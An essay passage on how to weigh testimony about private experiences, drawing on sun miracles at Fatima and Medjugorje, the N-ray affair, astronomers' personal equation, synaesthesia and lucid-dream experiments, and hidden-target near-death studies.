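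These cases offer a rough way to judge c. A believer may count many of them as real miracles, as the neighbour does with felt presences. But the Catholic Church rejected the visions at Heroldsbach in Germany and Necedah in Wisconsin, where crowds also saw the sun behave strangely. A Catholic who accepts those verdicts must agree that a crowd can see a spinning sun without the Virgin's help, unless demons caused it. Muse answers that God may have used a real object at Fatima and other methods elsewhere. That is possible, but it requires several kinds of miracle to explain what looks like one phenomenon.

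*A Buddhist Sun Miracle?* (Alexander, 2026) describes a case from outside Christianity, based on research by two other bloggers. On 6 September 1998, about 20,000 people gathered for a ceremony at the Dhammakaya Temple in Bangkok. Someone cried out that the movement's founder, the monk Luang Pu Sodh, had appeared in the sky with the sun at his heart. One witness saw the sun's colours shift from pink to blue to purple. Another said it rotated and was comfortable to look at for about 20 minutes, then became blindingly bright again.

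Unlike at Fatima, many people in Bangkok saw the monk's image, and nobody has yet found a Bangkok report of wet clothes suddenly drying, which some people at Fatima described in 1917. The Bangkok crowd had apparently just been meditating, and people in their movement often picture a Buddha with a crystal sphere in his belly. That could explain why they saw a monk with a shining sphere in his belly, but not why they saw the sun spin and change colour.

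Both crowds reported a spinning sun, which the Catholics attributed to Mary and the Buddhists to Luang Pu Sodh. If it is evidence for one, it should be equally good evidence for the other, so it can't do much to favour either. The crowds' agreement is better evidence for something they had in common, such as human eyes and a reason to keep looking at the sun. The evidence from Bangkok is limited, however, because Alexander quotes only two witnesses at length and some people there may have heard of Fatima.

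People can agree that they saw something unusual even when there was nothing unusual to see. In November 1978, a rumour spread in Iran that the faithful would see Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the full moon, and by one account millions of people said they did. Many also believed that "only miscreants and bastards would fail to see it". Under such pressure, people may report something they haven't seen, so c has to include the chance that people give the same report without having had the same experience.

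### A visit to Medjugorje

Pilgrims often report sun miracles at Medjugorje, where six children said in 1981 that the Virgin had appeared to them. *Waiting For The Miracle* describes a trip Alexander and his wife took there in April 2026. He wanted to find out how often people see the miracle. If it happens in the sky, a shopkeeper who has lived there for ten years should have seen about 520 times as many miracles as a pilgrim who stays a week. If religious excitement causes it, pilgrims might see it several times while shopkeepers never do.

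It was a good plan, but hardly anyone would talk to him. A shopkeeper who had lived there for twenty years, a hotel clerk who had been there for six months and two Romanian visitors had never seen anything odd about the sun. Their answers slightly favour the second explanation, but four people are far too few to settle anything.

Alexander also wanted to know whether suggestion alone could produce the effect, so he planned to point at the sun and tell his wife that the miracle was happening. At 6:33 p.m., two minutes before he planned to do this, she grabbed his shoulder and told him it was happening. The sun had stopped hurting her eyes and looked like a disc. It changed colour and seemed to pulse for about thirty seconds. Alexander, looking at the same sun partly behind thin cloud, found it too bright to watch for more than a few seconds. He noticed some odd afterimages but nothing he would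 call a miracle.

Two people who see different things in the same place can provide more information than two who agree. Alexander's wife seemed to see something in the sky that he didn't. Suppose 95% of people looking would notice a real event in the sky, but only half would see an effect that arose in their eyes. Her seeing it is then 1.9 times as likely if it happened in the sky (0.95 ÷ 0.5), but his failing to see it is ten times as likely if it arose in the eyes (0.5 ÷ 0.05). Together, their two experiences are about five times as likely if the effect arose in the eyes. These numbers are invented, and a believer could say that God chose to show the miracle only to her. Alexander's experience also counts against suggestion as a complete explanation, since his wife's excitement didn't make him see what she saw.

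A week or two after they got home to California, similar clouds appeared before a rainstorm. Alexander saw the afterimages again and called his wife outside, and she saw the whole effect a second time. By then she knew what to expect, so suggestion may have helped, but there was no shrine, crowd or prophecy. Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who saw the original miracle, reported in 1917 that he had later looked at the sun through similar clouds and seen the same colours and rotation. Muse cites a historian who thinks Coelho exaggerated, while the Fatima scholar Stanley Jaki, a Catholic priest, considered him entirely honest.

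### The afterimage explanation and its gaps

Alexander now thinks that most of what people saw came from afterimages and mild eye damage. He suggests that thin cloud dims the sun just enough for people to look at it, while bright clouds around it make it seem dimmer than it is. People are surprised that it doesn't hurt, so they keep staring. This leaves a strong afterimage directly over the sun, which makes the sun seem to turn yellow, blue and pink.

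When a person stares at the sun, their eyes drift by about one degree and jump back. The sun is only half a degree wide, so new afterimages form a halo around it. Each part of the halo is a slightly different age and changes colour at its own rate, which could look like movement. After several minutes, overstimulated cells in the eye might tint everything the person sees. Staring at the sun can cause lasting eye damage, and doctors have treated several Medjugorje pilgrims for it.

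This would explain why clouds matter, why people rarely notice the effect in daily life, and why it appears when a crowd has come to watch the sky. It would also explain how children could predict it. Alexander thinks the right clouds may occur every few days or weeks, so the only unusual thing needed on the promised day was thousands of people staring at the sun.

Muse objects that clouds thick enough to make the sun comfortable to watch would have hidden its disc or reduced it to a blur, whereas witnesses saw a sharp edge. The midday sun has a brightness of about a billion candelas per square metre. He first set the limit for comfortable viewing at about 1,000, so clouds would have had to dim the sun by a factor of a million. He has since raised the limit to about 10,000, which still requires dimming by a factor of 100,000. He also argues that a sun dim enough to watch in comfort was too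 dim to produce such strong effects in the eye, while one bright enough to produce them should have hurt to look at.

Alexander first answered that he had often seen the sun as a pale, sharp disc through cloud, and 13 of 16 respondents to an online poll said they had too. Muse thinks they misremember. Alexander later suggested that there is a narrow range of brightness, around 10,000 candelas per square metre, in which the sun is comfortable to look at but still leaves strong afterimages. His wife's experience supports part of this, since it shows that at least one person can overstimulate her eyes without discomfort. She felt no pain while staring, but afterwards tears were running down her face and a white spot covered the middle of her vision for several minutes.

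But she was looking at a low evening sun, and the crowd at Fatima was looking at a midday one. Alexander quotes an AI model's calculation that a thin layer of cloud, which people often don't notice, could let through about 14% of the midday sun's light. A somewhat thicker layer would let through about 5%, making the sun dimmer than it usually is in the evening. But even 5% of a billion is 50 million, or 5,000 times the brightness his explanation requires. Either the range is much wider than he thinks, or the veil over Fatima was much thicker, or the explanation is missing something. Some Medjugorje pilgrims also say they watched the miracle painlessly in a clear sky, which clouds can't explain.

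Alexander admits to other gaps in his theory. He has only a vague idea of why the sun seems to spin, and says he is unhappy with it. Nobody at Fatima described an ordinary afterimage, although his theory predicts strong ones. A few people said they had seen the colours without looking at the sun. He has to rely on errors of perception, judgement and memory to explain visions of the Virgin and wet clothes that dried within minutes. He also considered a form of Buddhist meditation in which people stare at a flame until its afterimage spins and changes colour. Daniel Ingram, who teaches it, thought the accounts from Fatima sounded very similar. Other experienced meditators were divided, and Alexander himself finds it hard to see how 70,000 untrained people could reach that stage in under a minute.

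Muse's brightness objection is therefore a serious problem for this explanation, but it does much less to support a miracle, because a common cause can exist even if nobody has worked out the details. The repeat in California, the sun's behaviour at shrines that the Church rejected and the couple's disagreement at Medjugorje are all more likely if the effect arises in the people looking than if something changes in the sky.

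### The five hundred and first witness

Before the trip, Alexander and his wife argued about what he should do if he saw the miracle. He said that anyone who sees the sun change colour and spin on an ordinary day has to become a Catholic. She replied that he already knew of about 500 people who had seen exactly that. They probably weren't all lying, and they said it had been clear, vivid and utterly convincing. Seeing it himself would only raise the number to about 501, she argued, so either he should already be a Catholic or seeing it shouldn't make him one.

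The formula supports her. If c is 0.1, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 10 with either 500 or 501 witnesses. His own experience would feel far more convincing than a stranger's, but the strangers had already told him it would feel that way. Knowing that he wasn't lying would add little, because 500 independent liars were never a plausible explanation.

Alexander answered that he might be a better witness than the others, because drugs had never made him see anything unreal and he had once felt nothing on stage at a hypnotist's show while everyone around him honked like geese. This is a reasonable point, since the formula assumes that a common cause fools everyone. Suppose that whatever fooled the 500 had only an even chance of fooling him. If he also reported the miracle, the probability of getting all 501 reports without a miracle would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the ratio would double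 from 10 to 20. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between an atheist and a Catholic. His resistance to hypnosis might also not protect him from an afterimage.

In the end she was the one who saw it. She called it "pretty cool", and neither of them converted.

By the same reasoning, a source that doesn't go wrong in the way human eyes and brains do, such as a camera, would add more evidence than another pilgrim. In videos from Medjugorje, people point at the sky and shout while the sun either looks normal or swells and shrinks as the camera adjusts its exposure. Alexander was at first impressed by a video from the Philippines in which the sun seemed to pulse in time with the crowd's gasps, but viewers pointed out that the sun changed when the camera moved. A camera should record a light that turns a whole field purple, though it could easily miss a vision that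 God puts into people's minds.

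## What public and repeatable observation adds

A crowd's excitement doesn't affect a camera, but watching the video is still a private experience, and so is reading a thermometer or a colleague's notes. If every observation ends as an experience in one person's mind, why should a physicist's experience of a dial be better evidence than the widow's experience of her husband?

Nobody can observe anything from outside their own mind, but when a physicist reads a dial, colleagues can read it too, connect a second one, or predict what it will show tomorrow. Such observations are intersubjective, meaning that different people can make and check them for themselves under stated conditions. Nobody has found a way to do this with a widow's sense of a presence.

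If the widow doubted that her chair was there, she could touch it, since a trick of the light would probably not affect her sense of touch. Her daughter could look too, which would catch a mistake caused by her mother's eyesight. A photograph would help if both women were seeing what they expected to see. Each check either makes a false sighting less likely or removes a possible shared cause of error. No set of checks removes them all, since the widow might be dreaming the chair, the camera and her daughter. But she can look again tomorrow, when a dream would have ended and the chair will still be there.

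The philosopher Karl Popper thought that science owes its objectivity to scientists checking one another's work, not to unusually impartial scientists. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he called this "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" (quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016). A scientist may be completely convinced of a theory, but colleagues will take this as a challenge to find something wrong with it. Popper called an experience public if everyone who takes the trouble can repeat it, and he contrasted such experiences with religious and aesthetic ones.

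According to NPTEL's *Science as Culture*, Popper held that every observation depends on some theory but can be independent of the theory it is used to test. For example, a doctor who reads a thermometer relies on a theory about how mercury expands, but that theory doesn't assume that the patient has malaria. When a mourner hears footsteps because she expects her husband, her observation depends on the belief it would be used to support. Popper also held that a feeling of conviction can never justify a scientific statement. This seems too strong, as does Locke's similar claim, because an "Aha!" can be good evidence. But psychologists know this only because they compared the feeling with answers that anyone can check.

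### N-rays

Trained observers can agree about something that isn't there. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after Nancy, his city and university. The claim was plausible, since physicists had discovered X-rays only eight years earlier. To detect N-rays, an observer in a darkened room watched a faint spark or a dimly glowing spot and judged whether it became slightly brighter. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reports that scientists published at least 30 papers confirming the rays in less than a year, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results.

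The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature* that Hines reprints. Wood couldn't see the spark change, and his hosts said his eyes weren't sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and say when he was blocking the rays with his hand. They never got it right, and they reported changes while his hand was still.

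In another experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observer located its bright places by moving a thin glowing line across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer still seemed to find them in the same places. He also asked the observers three times which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong each time. A steel file was supposed to make the hands of a dimly lit clock easier to see. Wood replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the observer still saw the improvement.

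Some of these tests are stronger than others. Someone guessing which way the prism faced would have a one in eight chance of being wrong three times in a row. Wood also admitted arriving with doubts, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But the test with the prism removed provides very strong evidence. If the prism had been bending the rays, the bright places should have moved or vanished without it. The observer reported the same positions either way, so those reports had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

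The observers shared a source of error because they were all judging changes at the limit of what the eye can detect and knew what they were supposed to see. People who imagine stripes while looking at noise are more likely to report that stripes are really there, and something similar probably happened in Nancy. If so, thirty papers added little to the evidence in the first.

Blondlot's side also had photographs, which seemed to remove the human eye from the experiment, but photographs are much less useful as independent evidence if the person taking them knows what they are supposed to show. The experimenter shifted the photographic plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which image was supposed to come out brighter, and the spark varied by about 25%. Wood suspected that the experimenter was unconsciously giving one image slightly more time.

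Wood proposed a better test with two sealed screens that looked identical. One would contain wet paper, which was supposed to block N-rays, and the other dry paper, which was supposed to let them through. One person would choose the screens and keep a record, while another took a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. This method, called blinding, prevents people's expectations from varying with the right answer, though it doesn't make anyone less biased.

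Irving Klotz writes in *The N-Ray Affair* (1980) that a French journal later invited Blondlot to take part in a blind test. Blondlot refused, saying that the phenomena were too delicate and that people should form their own opinions. By then few physicists were still looking for the rays.

### The personal equation

Disagreement between observers proved useful in astronomy. To time a star as it crossed a wire in the telescope, an astronomer listened to a clock tick every second. He noted how far the star was from the wire at the ticks just before and after it crossed, then estimated the time of crossing to a tenth of a second. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes how Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's times were 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne's.

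Maskelyne assumed that his own times were right and that Kinnebrook had fallen into bad habits. Kinnebrook's letters, which resurfaced in 1985, describe a months-long dispute over the observations. Lund (2023) argues in *‘A Vitious Way of Observing’* that if Maskelyne had taken his assistant seriously, astronomers might have discovered differences between observers twenty years earlier. Kinnebrook does seem to have been a poor observer, though. Mollon and Perkins reanalysed the original records and found that his timings were less regular than Maskelyne's, and that shortly before his dismissal he was rounding most of them.

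The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel read about the incident and suspected that even careful observers might differ involuntarily, so he compared himself with colleagues. According to the notes in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007), Henrik Walbeck recorded stars an average of 1.04 seconds later than Bessel, and Friedrich Argelander 1.22 seconds later. Bessel worked out indirectly that Wilhelm Struve must record them 0.80 seconds later than he did. Struve and Argelander should therefore differ by 0.42 seconds, which they could check because Argelander was about to visit Struve.

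The prediction failed. Edwin Boring's *A History of Experimental Psychology* puts the actual difference at only about 0.2 seconds. This failure suggested that observers also change over time. Bessel admitted in a letter to Struve that he was certainly not observing correctly, but said that at least two of the other three observers weren't either, and nobody could say who was right.

Astronomers could correct for what they later called the personal equation, the steady difference between one observer's times and another's. If Argelander's times are 1.22 seconds later than Bessel's, subtracting 1.22 seconds from them makes the two sets comparable, even if both men are wrong about the true time. Having one person make a whole series of observations was even simpler, because subtracting one time from another cancels out a constant delay.

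In 1883, according to Museums Victoria, Pietro Baracchi travelled to each Australian observatory to compare his timing with that of the main observers there. The differences were usually no more than a quarter to a third of a second, but an error of a quarter of a second would misplace an observatory in southern Australia by about 100 metres. *Astronomers Mark Time* (Schaffer, 1988) describes how observatories also introduced machines to record the times and kept a close watch on junior observers.

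A biased observer can be very useful once someone has measured the bias. Argelander's delay was involuntary, and he needed another person looking at the same star to discover it, because he couldn't have found it by examining his own experience.

### Synaesthesia and lucid dreams

Reports of private experiences can pass public tests. People with synaesthesia might see the letter A as red, or see a colour when they hear a word. Nobody else can see these colours, so a sceptic could say that such people are just imaginative. But if someone really sees a particular colour with each word, they should name the same colours when asked again much later.

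For *Coloured Speech Perception* (1993), Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked nine people with synaesthesia which colours they saw with various words, then asked again a year later. Their answers matched 92% of the time. People without synaesthesia, who had to make up colours, gave matching answers only 38% of the time after one week.

A person with a good memory for word–colour pairs could pass this test, so Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard tried visual search in 2001. They briefly showed people a page of black symbols, some of which formed a hidden shape, such as a triangle of 2s among 5s. The triangle should be easier to find for someone who sees the 2s as red and the 5s as green. Two people with synaesthesia identified the shape 81% of the time, compared with 59% for other people.

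Later results were less impressive. Nicolas Rothen and Beat Meier found no significant advantage among 13 people with synaesthesia in 2009. Jamie Ward and colleagues found one among 36 the next year, but the shapes didn't stand out as they would have in real colours. The consistency result is much more secure than the search result. Together they are good evidence that these people have the experiences they describe, though not that the ink is red.

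Lucid dreamers say that they sometimes know they are dreaming while still asleep. Sceptics suspected that the dreamers were briefly awake or made up the story afterwards. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, most muscles are paralysed but the eyes still move, so Keith Hearne in Britain and then Stephen LaBerge in the United States asked dreamers to move their eyes in an agreed pattern as soon as they knew they were dreaming.

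*Lucid Dreaming Verified by Volitional Communication during REM Sleep* (LaBerge et al., 1981) describes 34 nights with five sleepers, who reported 35 lucid dreams and said they had signalled in 30 of them. A judge who didn't know when the reports had been made compared each one with the night's recording. In 24 of the 30 cases, the judge picked out the correct half-minute from the eye movements. The recordings also showed that the signallers were in REM sleep.

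In *Real-Time Dialogue between Experimenters and Dreamers during REM Sleep* (2021), Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked sleepers questions, including simple sums, after the sleepers had signalled that they were dreaming. Out of 158 attempts, 29 got correct answers, 5 got wrong ones, 28 got unclear ones and 96 got no response. The success rate was only 18%, but 29 of the 34 clear answers were right, which is hard to explain if the sleepers weren't hearing the questions. A test that people usually fail can still provide strong evidence if false successes are much rarer than real ones.

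### Hidden targets and near-death experiences

Some people revived after cardiac arrest say that they floated near the ceiling and watched the doctors at work. This claim about the external world can be tested, because someone near the ceiling should be able to see an object on top of a high shelf. Researchers can choose the object at random, so they know how often a guess would be right, whereas nobody knows how often a feeling that someone is present would be right by chance.

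The first AWARE (awareness during resuscitation) study put about a thousand shelves in 15 hospitals, each with a picture facing the ceiling. Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* reports that after 2,060 cardiac arrests, 330 patients survived and about 140 were eligible for the study. Fifty-five of these remembered something, nine had a near-death experience, and two of the nine recalled seeing or hearing their own resuscitation. But 78% of the arrests, including those of these two patients, happened in rooms without shelves, so nobody who reported watching from above could have seen a picture.

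One of the two, a man of 57, described a heavily built, bald man in blue scrubs and an automated voice saying "shock the patient". Medical records supported his account. But he also said he saw the man the next day, and he could have heard the voice. The review *What happens in the brain when we die?* notes that the study didn't explicitly exclude memories reconstructed from expectation or earlier knowledge. A hidden picture would have dealt with this problem, because he couldn't have guessed it from hospital routine or come across it the next day.

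Such research is slow. If two in 2,060 cardiac arrests lead to a report of this kind, and 22% of arrests happen near a shelf, researchers would need about 4,700 arrests to get one case they could test.

In the second study, researchers brought a tablet computer displaying a picture to the patient. Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, report that of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Six had what the researchers call a "recalled experience of death", but nobody identified the picture. One person identified the sounds played through headphones. That might show that someone can hear during resuscitation, which would be important, but it isn't evidence of seeing from the ceiling.

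Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, avoided the low survival rate by studying planned operations in which surgeons cool the body and stop the circulation. They interviewed 35 of their 36 patients. None remembered the picture or the words played through the headphones, "apple, pear, banana". But when the researchers asked them to name three fruits at random, three patients named those three, and Ross and colleagues suggest they may have learned the words unconsciously.

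Guessing could easily explain this. If patients chose three fruits at random from five common ones that included these three, one in ten would be right, because there are ten possible combinations. Among 35 patients, that would produce three or four successes. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the words, which would have shown the real guessing rate.

*Lapses of the Heart* (Sterz, Berger and colleagues, 2023) continued the first AWARE study's method in Vienna for seven more years. The team fixed a laptop above one emergency bed that displayed pictures chosen at random from a set of 29. The main interviewer didn't know what the pictures were. The team agreed not to look up which picture had been showing until the study was over, and the computer recorded any attempt to do so.

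Sterz and colleagues interviewed 126 patients, and 20 gave detailed accounts. Only one account seemed worth checking. A 79-year-old woman had seen a field of pink flowers like water lilies and thought the staff had displayed it for her. Years later, the team checked the record of which picture had been displayed, and it didn't resemble flowers. They say that this vindicates the view that consciousness depends only on the brain. One mismatch can't establish that, especially since she hadn't said she was looking down from the ceiling. But the team handled the case well, because if they had looked earlier and been less strict, they might have found some pink in one of the 29 pictures and counted it as a match.

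In these studies, nobody correctly identified a hidden picture. This is only weak evidence against perception from outside the body, because so few people who reported it were near a target. *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity* (Weiler, Pehlivanova and Cozzolino, 2026) argues that such tests are also poorly suited to the experience. That is plausible, since a person who seems to be watching their own death may have no interest in a picture on a shelf. Suppose only one in five would notice the picture. Each failure would then mean little, but a correct description would still be impressive, because someone guessing from the Vienna set would be right only one time in 29.

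Weiler and colleagues also say that the researcher's intention could affect the result. If researchers use this to explain failures after they occur, no result could count against the claim. They would need to say beforehand which intentions should work.

Collections of striking cases can't replace these tests. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale*, a recent tool for rating such cases, defines veridical perceptions as reports that independent observers later corroborate. A collection of cases that meet this definition leaves out patients who described the room wrongly.

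### Turning a private experience into a test

These tests share a procedure that people can use for other private experiences. Before looking at any results, investigators state what should happen if the claim is true but probably would not if it is false. They hide the right answer from anyone who could influence or judge the outcome. Then they count every attempt, including the failures.

The psychologist Robert Thouless devised a public test of life after death. In 1948 he published passages in cipher and said that he would try to communicate the keys after he died. A wrong key wouldn't turn the cipher into sensible English, so chance successes were almost impossible. *Two Tests of Survival After Death* (1989), by Ian Stevenson, Arthur Oram and Betty Markwick, reports that after Thouless died in 1984, people sent in keys they believed came from him, and none worked. Thouless may have forgotten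 the keys or been unable to send them, so the failure doesn't show that he didn't survive, but it counts against the more specific claim that he survived and could communicate the keys as planned.

Suppose the widow thinks her husband can see things she can't and would tell her about them. Her neighbour could roll a ten-sided die each evening to choose one of ten agreed objects, lock it in a box, and go home without seeing her. The widow would write down which object she senses her husband is describing. After twenty evenings, her daughter would open the record and count the matches.

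If the widow were only guessing, she would be right about twice in 20 tries. If her husband's help would make her right half the time, each success multiplies the odds that he is helping by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. Ten successes and ten failures would multiply the odds by about 27,000, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would become about 27 to 1. Two successes and eighteen failures would divide the odds by about 1,600.

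Even ten successes wouldn't prove that the information came from her husband. The neighbour might have left a clue, or the widow might have some other unusual ability. Other people would need to repeat the test with a different box and neighbour, preferably with a magician watching for tricks.

She might reply that he would never play guessing games. She knew him, so she may be right. In that case the test has no bearing on whether he visits her, and she should say so before the box is opened, not after eighteen failures. She may also be unable to think of anything his presence would change except her own feelings. Her claim could still be true, but nobody, including her, could use this method to find out.

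### Events that happen once, failed replications and pain

An event that can't be repeated on request can still leave public evidence. In 1803, people near L'Aigle in Normandy said that stones had fallen from the sky, which many scholars thought was impossible. The French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He questioned people in different villages and mapped where the roughly 3,000 stones lay, and his report persuaded most of the doubters. Anyone could pick up a stone and see that it was unlike the local rock. If an event leaves no public evidence, people may never learn whether it happened, however honest the witnesses are.

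Published experiments can be wrong too. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) reports the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Some of the repeats may have missed real effects, but a single psychology experiment is still weaker evidence than it looks, whether it explains away religious visions or supports telepathy. Because the original researchers had described their methods, other people could check which results held up.

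For some questions, there is no substitute for asking the person. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Tor Wager and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% accuracy in healthy volunteers. But they knew which heat was painful because the volunteers had told them. If a patient says that her back hurts and a scan doesn't show the pattern, her doctor has more reason to doubt the scan than the pain. She could still be wrong about the cause, and the doctor may need an X-ray to find it.
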